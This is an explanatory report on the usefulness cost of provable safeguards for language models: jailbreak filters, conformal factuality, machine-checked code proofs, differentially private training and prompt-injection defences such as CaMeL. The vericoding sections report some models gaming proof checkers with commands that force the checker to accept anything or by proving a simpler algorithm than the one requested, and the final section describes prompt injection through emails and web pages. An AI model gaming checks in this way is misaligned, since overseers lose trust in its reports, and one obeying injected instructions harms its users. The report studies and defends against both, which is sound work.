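The losses are not directly comparable, because each guarantee covers a different set of situations.

| Guarantee | What the proof covers | Main gap | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | A limited number of tokens added to a prompt that the filter would flag | Reworded requests | 2–3% of harmless prompts; 16–27 points of instruction following in the retest |
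| Capped miss rate | Attacks like those in the labelled sample | Attackers who adapt | 3–15 points of harmless requests at a 10% cap |
| Domain certificate | Every prompt, for one off-topic answer at a time | All off-topic answers together | 6.7 points at 10⁻⁵; 25.7 at 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Constrained decoding | The form of every finished output | Content | Depends on the task; sometimes a gain |
| Poisoning certificate, 20 shards | About 20–26 tokens, against one planted example | Longer texts and attacks through the prompt | 20 model runs per token; quality loss unclear |
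| Near access-freeness | One independent prompt | Repeated prompts | No significant loss reported |

Constrained decoding covers the broadest range of prompts and is among the restrictions that reduce usefulness least, because a program can check exactly whether text follows a grammar without judging what the text means. An operator can guarantee that a model's data is in a valid format with almost no loss of usefulness, but the data may still be wrong. Near access-freeness also appears to reduce usefulness only slightly, but its guarantee can stop applying when an ordinary user asks a second question.

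When researchers tightened a guarantee about meaning, the model's usefulness usually fell quickly. Lowering the domain certificate's bound from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ almost quadrupled the loss, and still did not usefully limit the total probability of off-topic text. None of the six guarantees proves that a general chatbot will never write something harmful, so these measurements do not show how much usefulness would be lost by proving that.

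## Systems that release only proved or statistically guaranteed output

A domain certificate can keep a medical chatbot on medical topics, but it can't prevent wrong answers about them. Another approach leaves the model unchanged, checks its output, and releases only what passes. This makes the system less useful because it withholds good output that it cannot prove or statistically guarantee, and checking uses resources.

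A statistical check limits how often factual answers contain an error, and a mathematical proof shows that a computer program meets its specification. Developers can release only output that passes a check wherever a checker exists, including for physical designs that must satisfy stated limits and chatbot answers that a company compares with its written policies.

### How conformal factuality works

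Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality in 2024. The operator chooses a tolerated error rate, α, and the method guarantees that the chance of an answer containing a false claim is at most α. It needs a sample of questions for which somebody has labelled every claim in the model's answers as true or false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set out the procedure:

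1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring program rates how likely each claim is to be true, for example from 0 to 1.
3. For each of the n labelled questions, the system records the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim is true. A threshold at that level would have removed every false claim from that answer.
4. The system sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
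5. From each new answer, the system drops every claim that does not score above the threshold. A language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose there are nine labelled questions, and the highest-scoring false claim for each scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.91. With α = 20%, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.72. If a new answer contains five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40, the system keeps the first three. With α = 10%, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the system keeps only one. With α = 5%, the position rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the system has to withhold everything. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 labelled questions, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

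The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, although nobody has labelled it. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth labelled score. If it is no higher, the filter removes the claim and everything released is true.

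The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. A poor scoring program gives some false claims high scores, which raises the threshold, so few true claims pass it and the output is less useful.

The guarantee limits the average failure rate across all questions. If 80% of questions concern famous people and 20% concern obscure ones, a filter that fails on every question about an obscure person still meets a 20% limit on failures, as long as it never fails on the rest. An answer also counts as wrong if it contains a single false claim. If each claim were independently right 99% of the time, an answer with 20 claims would be free of errors only 82% of the time. Long answers therefore need a much stricter filter than short ones.

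Here, a claim is "true" if the labeller accepted it as true, so systematic mistakes in the labels carry over into the guarantee. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-5-nano, to label claims, and compared its labels with human ones.

### How much of an answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee error-free answers 80–90% of the time while keeping most of the model's original output. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that the amount kept is the natural measure of quality because longer, more detailed answers help people more, so the best filter meets the guarantee with the fewest deletions.

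Chen and colleagues object to another common measure, the share of answers that contain no false claim, because it counts an empty answer as a success. If a filter empties 40 of 100 answers and 54 of the other 60 are free of errors, the measure gives 94%, but only 54 people receive a correct answer.

The tests covered biographies, competition mathematics and questions typed into a search engine. The models answering the questions always had a reference text sufficient to answer them, so an empty answer was a failure and not a sensible refusal. At high factuality targets, many answers were empty, and every scoring method kept few of the true claims. The filter also cannot repair an answer, because it only deletes claims.

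To separate the filter's effect from the model's own mistakes, Chen and colleagues took the questions whose unfiltered answers contained enough correct information and counted how often the filtered answers still did. This mattered most on the mathematics and search questions, where many unfiltered answers were already inadequate.

Better scoring would reduce the loss, but larger models did not reliably score better. In the Qwen3 family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. Asking a model for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking it to reason step by step made no consistent difference. DeBERTa, a small specialised program that checks whether a document supports a sentence, matched or beat the language models on the biographies.

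Chen and colleagues say that DeBERTa needs over 100 times less computation than the language model gpt-oss-20b, but their estimates for a single pass give a ratio of about 29. The larger figure fits if the language model rates each claim five times, as it did in their averaged tests. At either ratio, scoring claims with a small model adds little to the computation needed for an answer, and the main drawback of the guarantee is the deleted text.

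Deleting individual claims does more damage when the claims depend on each other. If the filter removes the second step of a calculation, the third no longer makes sense, even if it is correct. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) therefore selects among whole answers. It adds up the factuality scores of the claims in each candidate, favours candidates that pass a calibrated threshold, and can explicitly decline to answer. In its experiments, this method kept to the chosen factuality level and gave significantly more useful answers than deleting claims afterwards, especially when the claims were closely connected, so part of the measured loss in usefulness comes from the deletion method rather than the guarantee.

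### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

The ranking argument fails if the new answers differ systematically from the labelled ones. In the nine-question example, suppose a new model's false claims are more convincing, so that the highest-scoring false claim for each question scores 0.15 higher. Only six of the nine scores would then be at or below the 0.72 threshold, so the filter would let an error through on a third of such questions, although the operator had set a limit of a fifth.

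Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on human-labelled claims that GPT-4 had written, then applied it to the answers of smaller open models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large in mathematics. Some scoring methods that compare claims with a document still seemed to meet the target, but they deleted many more true claims. These methods behaved differently with other models.

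In another test, they replaced a tenth, a quarter or half of the true claims in new answers with plausible falsehoods. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding similar falsehoods to the labelled sample could restore the guarantee, but only if the sample contained at least as many as the new answers did. The threshold then became so strict that the filter left far more answers empty. An operator seldom knows how many convincing falsehoods to expect, and so has to choose between a guarantee that may not hold and a filter that deletes too much.

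Even a change in the model's settings can make a system less reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same and varied quantization and temperature across eight small models and four datasets. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Tests that calibrated and ran a system with the same settings substantially overstated its reliability after the settings changed.

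In Moon and Varshney's ranking, these are distributional guarantees, and they do not cover an attacker who chooses the questions. To keep the guarantee, an operator needs new labels whenever the model, its settings or the customers' questions change appreciably. Labelling is therefore a recurring expense, unlike a proof about a finished program.

### Programs that come with a proof

A program's specification usually states what its input must look like and what must then be true of its output. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a program must add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires both lists to contain only 0s and 1s. If they do, the result must also contain only 0s and 1s, and its value must equal the sum of the two inputs. "Vericoding" means giving a language model such a specification and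 asking for a program and a proof that passes a checker.

If the checker rejects the proof, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which tries again up to a fixed limit. If every attempt fails, a system that releases only proved programs withholds its output. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing is one of the best uses of language models because the checker will reject any nonsense they invent.

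Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which checks Rust programs. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automated solver, while in Lean the author guides the proof step by step. Models usually had five attempts at each task.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

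Bursuc and colleagues emphasise the rates in the last row, but a customer who runs a single model gets at best 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. Running several models is a reasonable way to solve more tasks, because the checker can identify a valid proof whichever model wrote it. The customer pays for the extra computation but gets solutions to some tasks that a single model would have failed.

Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote programs easily but struggled to prove them correct, which caused most of the failures. They suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because a Verus proof must account for the limited size of a computer's integers, while Dafny's integers have no size limit. Because Verus verifies Rust code, a developer who needs fast Rust code loses more coverage than one who can work in Dafny. In Lean, the models had also been trained on more mathematics than program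 verification.

Models improved quickly on DafnyBench, an older and easier test in which the model gets a finished program and only has to add the missing hints that the checker needs. The best model solved 68% of the 782 tasks in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% in 2025. Counting every task that at least one tested model solved raises the figure to 96%, but that is not comparable with the single-model result from 2024. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that DafnyBench does not fully test whether models can repair faulty specifications or proofs in large codebases.

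*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 77 harder tasks, all textbook algorithms, such as finding the shortest route through a network or keeping a search tree balanced. The proofs have to show that a property holds across a whole data structure, whereas many earlier tasks needed only local reasoning. The specifications mean the same thing in all three languages, which makes comparing the languages fairer. In the table, the first figure is the share of tasks for which the checker accepted the program. The second excludes accepted programs that a language model judged not to be the requested algorithm.

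| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 15 rounds | 41.6% / 30.5% | 7.8% / 6.5% | 5.2% / 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 tries of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, 10 tries of 15 rounds | 32.5% / 29.9% | 13.0% / 13.0% | 6.5% / 6.5% |

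With Gemini 3 Flash and Dafny, a system that released only proved programs would have answered 43 of the 77 requests and withheld answers to the other 34. The judge rejected 12 of those 43 programs. Some models had used commands that make the checker assume a contradiction, after which it accepts anything. Others had proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as one without the step that makes it fast. The specification covered the correct result but not the speed, so the simpler program's proof was valid.

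Repeated attempts helped the stronger models most. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of corrections, while GPT-OSS-120B soon stopped improving. The budgets differ between models, so the table does not reliably show which model is best.

Newer models have since replaced all the models that earned these scores. Tasks in the vericoding benchmark also typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, whereas by autumn 2026 AI systems were producing proofs about much larger programs.

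### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a verification firm, used Claude to prove security properties of existing open-source software. The software came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs.

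The team restated the expected outcomes of the existing tests as mathematical properties of the compiled programs, the instructions that the processor runs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points in 123 libraries. They show that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

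OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, whereas formal verification had historically required years of expert effort.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed. One was a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Where Claude had to change a program, the guarantee covers only the repaired version, so anyone still running the old one is not protected.

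The 239 entry points are all successes, so they do not give a success rate. Claude could not prove the required properties for some other targets, and Anthropic published the specifications for those too. These unproved targets are lost coverage, in the sense used for the benchmarks. But a library works just as well without a proof, so the loss matters only to an operator who refuses to run unproved software.

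The guarantee has other limits. The proofs model each program as running in a single thread, with all its components built in and a fixed amount of memory. They use a model of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. According to OpenNET, this leaves out errors caused by multiple threads, by components loaded while the program runs, and by faulty hardware. The proofs also cover only the chosen entry points, so a library may have bugs elsewhere.

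Another project in 2026 proved a theorem about an operating system kernel, the central program that controls a computer. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof for xv6, a small teaching system, in 102 days, including the time spent building the proof framework from scratch. The kernel's 6,657 lines of code compile to 8,725 instructions, so the proof averages about 183 lines per instruction. The library proofs average about 33 lines per instruction, but they cover simpler properties and leave out concurrency.

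Rocq checks all these lines, so nobody has to read them. The proof takes the developer extra work when writing the program and again when changing it, but the customer gets the same program. The proof also doesn't slow the finished program down, unlike randomized smoothing, which needs repeated runs.

### Specifications become the expensive part

When proofs took years, stating what to prove was a small part of the work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now writing specifications, modeling the system's surroundings and choosing assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the measured error rates support it.

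A faulty specification is easy to write. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that returns the list 1, 2, 3 for every input satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A checker cannot detect this omission, because the incomplete specification is still consistent.

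Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of programs that had passed the checker. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and about 15% were poor translations from another language. If these groups don't overlap, only about 76% of accepted programs were proved to do what was originally intended. The sample was small, with five programs for each language and source. Zhao and colleagues cite a separate review that found errors in 10% of the specifications in the Verina benchmark, whose authors had validated them with tests.

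Mathematics has the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers, many with machine-checked proofs. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem their paper claimed. The proof checker does not catch this error because it takes the statement as given.

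Weak specifications can also make a system look more capable than it is. GPT-5 solved 17.9% of Bursuc and colleagues' main set of Lean tasks, but 38% of the 4,006 Lean tasks they kept separate because the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the specifications may not account for the whole gap.

Careful specification takes expert labour. For the 77 algorithms in AlgoVeri, specialists wrote and reviewed the specifications by hand in each of the three languages. For some of the hardest tasks, they also split the specification into clauses and proved that each clause could be satisfied and that omitting it would admit an unwanted program. Ordinary tests are a weaker check because they cover only particular inputs, while a specification covers every possible input.

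Anthropic's team avoided most of this work by reusing existing tests, which let it cover 123 libraries in a few weeks but also made the guarantee narrow. Almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash, so that property needs no discussion. But a compression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it would pass unless the original test happened to check the result.

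The same project also attempted richer specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the version of Python most people use. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the remaining differences as known edge cases. The proof could not replace this comparison because it relates the interpreter to the formal description, not to CPython.

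Bursuc and colleagues note that some specifications are so detailed that they simply repeat the algorithm in another form. The proof shows that the two versions agree, but it doesn't catch a mistake in the reasoning behind both. A short, general specification is easier for a person to check, but it is often harder to prove that a program meets it. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most by letting people write specifications they can understand.

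Formalising a program can be worthwhile even without a complete proof. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a collection of software tools. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that finding them does not establish that the code is now correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) makes the related complaint that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

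### A proof about code is not a proof about the model

When a checker accepts a program that Claude wrote, the guarantee covers only that program. Claude might still write a faulty program for the next request or leave a proof unfinished. If the specification is right and the checker works, the guarantee would be just as strong had a careless student or a hostile model written the program.

The main attraction of this approach is that a proof checker makes it unnecessary to prove that the model is honest or competent, at least for the output it can check. Nobody has yet proved either of a frontier language model. The checker also limits how much can go wrong when a model tries to cheat. Bursuc and colleagues searched the models' answers for commands that switch the checker off and prevented models from rewriting the specification. They had also expected that a model might comment out the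 specification so that the checker would ignore it, but none tried this.

The protection covers only what the specification states. A program that encrypts every file on a disk can meet a correct specification for encryption and still be used for extortion. If the same model writes both the specification and the program, both can contain the same misreading of the request, or the specification can state a property that is merely easy to prove. A person who cannot read the formal language has to trust the model's explanation of the specification, and the proof does not cover that explanation.

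Verifying the software that runs a language model would not solve this either. A proof might show that the software multiplies the model's billions of numbers correctly and never crashes, but the model could still give dangerous advice. Restricting the advice would again require a formal definition of harm.

More of a model's behavior goes unchecked when it acts as an agent. A programming agent may deliver a proved program, but it also reads web pages, installs software and sends messages while it works. The program's proof does not cover those actions, so an operator who wants guarantees about them has to restrict the agent separately.

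## Language models trained with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much a language model's behaviour can depend on any one record in its training data, whatever anyone later types into it. This guarantee covers the model itself, whereas a proof about a program that Claude wrote covers only the program. Google has released models with differential privacy alongside similar ones without it, which makes the loss of usefulness easier to measure than for most provable restrictions.

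### What ε and δ limit

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D, and then trains another on D′, which differs from D by one record. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding one record to the training data can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a tiny amount δ. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If a model trained without a person's record has a one-in-a-million chance of writing out their phone number, a model trained with it has a chance of at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

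A large ε guarantees very little privacy. Suppose an attacker initially thinks a record is as likely as not to be in the training data. Leaving δ aside, studying the model can make the attacker at most 73% sure with ε = 1, 88% sure with ε = 2 and 99.995% sure with ε = 10. Yet Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, describe ε = 10 as a reasonable guarantee for machine learning and ε = 1 as a strong one. They cite tests suggesting that real models leak less than the worst case the formula allows. They may well be right, but then much of the protection at ε = 10 is supported by tests rather than proven.

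The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record, which may be one passage of text or everything that one person has contributed.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the change to the model's parameters that would best improve its answer on that example. It averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters and repeats. The usual private method, DP-SGD, changes this routine:

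1. The program draws the batch at random.
2. It calculates each example's gradient separately and shortens ("clips") any that exceeds a fixed length, here taken as 1. No single example can then have a large effect.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every parameter.
4. It divides by the batch size and adjusts the parameters.
5. An accounting program tracks the privacy spent, which depends on the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

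Developers usually choose ε, the batch size and the number of steps first, then use the accounting program to calculate how much noise to add.

The noise has to be large enough to hide one example, whatever the batch size, so it matters less in a larger batch. Google's private model VaultGemma has about a billion parameters, and the noise on each had a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives the noise a total length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,000. The batch held about 518,000 examples, so the clipped gradients could add up to at most 518,000, which is 27 times the length of the noise. With a batch of 1,024, the same noise would be 19 times as long as the largest possible sum. The total noise also grows with the number of parameters, which is one reason to keep the model small.

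### Smaller models and much more text

Larger batches take computing power away from the rest of training. The number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

so on a fixed budget, a batch ten times larger requires a smaller model or fewer steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained models that fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise, and fitted curves to the results.

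With 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. Developers normally use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but for private training with ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. Less suitable ways of splitting the computing budget needed 5 to 100 times as much computing to match the best split, so some of the lost usefulness in earlier private models probably came from copying ordinary training recipes.

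More computing power helps only up to a point, which depends on ε and the amount of data. The table gives some of McKenna and colleagues' estimates of that point. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Records | ε | Operations | Loss | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million |
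| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.15 | 70 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.36 | 330 million |

At a loss of 3.73, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 42 equally likely tokens. The equivalent number is about 10 at a loss of 2.26 and about 4 at 1.36. Increasing the number of records tenfold lowers the loss about as much as increasing ε sixteenfold. An organisation with enough data can therefore offer a strong privacy guarantee without a worse model, but it needs far more computing power. With ε = 1, going from 10 million to 100 million records raises the useful amount of computing power about 140-fold.

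Weakening the guarantee is a less effective way to avoid the loss of usefulness. Even with ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against an attacker trying to identify training records, the best ratio of text to parameters behaved more like the ratio for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results that follow the same pattern for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another on which guessing would score about 33%, Llama 3.2 1B scored 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 48.3% with ε = 8 and 46.2% with ε = 3. Almost all of the loss was already present at ε = 8, the weakest guarantee tested.

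McKenna and colleagues suggest training a private model with a billion parameters on data from a billion people, with ε set to about 10 and about 10²³ operations. They note that without the guarantee, a developer could train a model of about 20 billion parameters on roughly two billion examples. They extrapolated these figures from smaller models of one type.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with a privacy guarantee from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. The model's final loss was within 1% of what their version of the scaling laws had predicted.

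Training ran for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the 13-trillion-token dataset, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The same amount of computation would train a model with about 50 billion parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first language model of this size trained privately from scratch, and no larger one seems to have appeared by December 2026. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, which Google treats as its non-private counterpart, and OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019.

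| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on all four tests, by between 3 points on SIQA and 29 points on TriviaQA, where its score is 72% lower. TriviaQA is the only one of the four that isn't multiple choice, so the weaker model can't gain points there by picking answers at random. VaultGemma used the training data of the earlier Gemma 2 series, so some of the gap may come from improvements between the two generations that are unrelated to privacy.

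Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing VaultGemma for Google, wrote that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This lag is a rough measure because it would vary with the test. VaultGemma is level with GPT-2 on school science, nine points behind on HellaSwag and five points ahead on trivia. The comparison is also limited to small models, and VaultGemma was much further behind the ordinary models far larger than Gemma 3 1B that a buyer could choose in 2025. A five-year lag does not mean that private models will match today's ordinary ones in five years, since that depends on whether private training improves as quickly as ordinary training did.

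Some of this loss may come from protection that a particular product does not need. DP-SGD protects training records even from someone who has a copy of the model's parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that users of a deployed model usually see only its outputs. VaultGemma needs the stronger protection because anyone can download it.

### Text and facts that recur

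To test for memorization, Google took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even allowing for small differences, while every non-private Gemma model sometimes did.

The test mostly covered text that was unlikely to recur. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

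This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If the same text appears in two sequences, the permitted factor is e^ε × e^ε, and each further copy multiplies it by e^ε again. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For seven copies with ε = 2, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is almost no limit. A long document also spans several sequences, so a secret mentioned throughout it has less protection than one mentioned once.

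The same rule determines which facts the model can supply. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but generally can supply one that occurs in many. The guarantee applies equally to a patient's diagnosis and an obscure historical date, so private training suppresses both. This probably explains much of the low TriviaQA score.

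A private model may still make claims about things it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real article supported. On scientific subjects, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's mix of training data but has twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although all the articles were written after its training ended. The scoring program often disagreed with human raters, but in a smaller check, the raters also found more unsupported claims from a privately fine-tuned model than from an ordinary one.

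Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. On articles about AI, it scored 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary training. After private training, it scored 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, so the model gained nothing from the articles at the stricter setting. The scaling laws are consistent with this result, since 20,000 articles are very little data for private training.

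The same researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to test how often a fact must recur for the model to learn it. Training went through the data 15 times. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With noise at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε of 13 or less the model learned none of the facts. The noise was unusually damaging because the dataset was tiny. VaultGemma has a stricter guarantee and still answers some trivia questions, because its huge batches reduce the effect of the noise.

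### Gboard

On Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, the loss of usefulness was small enough for mass use. Its language models suggest the next word and rank possible corrections. Each phone calculates an update from its owner's typing, clips it and sends it, but not the text, to Google. The server combines at least 6,500 of these updates and adds noise. The guarantee protects everything one user has typed (*Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023), which is much broader than the single sequence VaultGemma protects.

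In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran live tests on users to compare new private models with the models already in use. In five European markets, the private models replaced simple models based on counts of word sequences, and users picked suggestions 3% to 8% more often. Four markets provide a better test of how much the guarantee reduces usefulness, because the old models there were neural networks without the guarantee.

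| Market | Change in suggestions picked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English, US | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| English, India | +0.19% | +0.40% |
| Spanish, Mexico | −0.15% | +0.29% |

The measured loss in usefulness is close to zero. But the comparison is with earlier production models, not the same models retrained without noise, so other improvements, such as better pretraining on public text, may hide a small loss.

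Google then required the guarantee for all new Gboard language models trained on user data. According to Xu and Zhang, it had launched more than 30 by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The Brazilian model reached 0.994 by combining updates from more than 12,000 phones in each round and using each phone at most twice in 2,000 rounds. The model for Spain, which has fewer users, had an ε of 3.42.

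Predicting the next word is well suited to private training. Millions of people type the same common phrases, so the model can learn them without relying on any one person, and the task requires few rare facts. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's size, and the device populations ranged from about 0.8 million to 16.6 million. A bad suggestion also does the user almost no harm.

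Gboard's models also train first on public web pages, without any privacy guarantee. In one test, this cut about 1,000 rounds from the private stage, and fewer rounds mean less privacy loss. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can mislead, because the guarantee does not cover anything the model memorised from the public text. Gboard's guarantee also assumes that phones follow the training procedure correctly, and it does not count the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning.

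*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that training large language models on phones strains the system's computing and communication. For proofreading in Gboard, Google instead has a large model write artificial messages and uses small, privately trained models to help judge which ones resemble real typing. The proofreading model then learns from the artificial messages, with more weight on the realistic ones. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that moves training from phones to servers to improve speed, accuracy and the range of devices that can take part. According to the announcement, outsiders can verify the system's privacy guarantees.

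## Tasks that agents lose when protected against prompt injection

An agent reads emails, files and web pages while it works. Anyone who can write to one of these can try to give the agent instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Nobody has proved that a language model will ignore such instructions, so the available guarantees come from the software around the model, which restricts what an agent may do with untrusted data. Agents under these restrictions have usually completed about 40% to 70% fewer banking and messaging tasks than comparable agents without them. Designers have recovered some of the lost tasks, mostly by weakening the guarantee.

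### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and has three parts:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never reads untrusted data.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, such as a date or a summary. It cannot call tools.
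3. An interpreter runs the program line by line. It labels every value by where it came from and who may read it, and checks each tool call against a policy before carrying it out.

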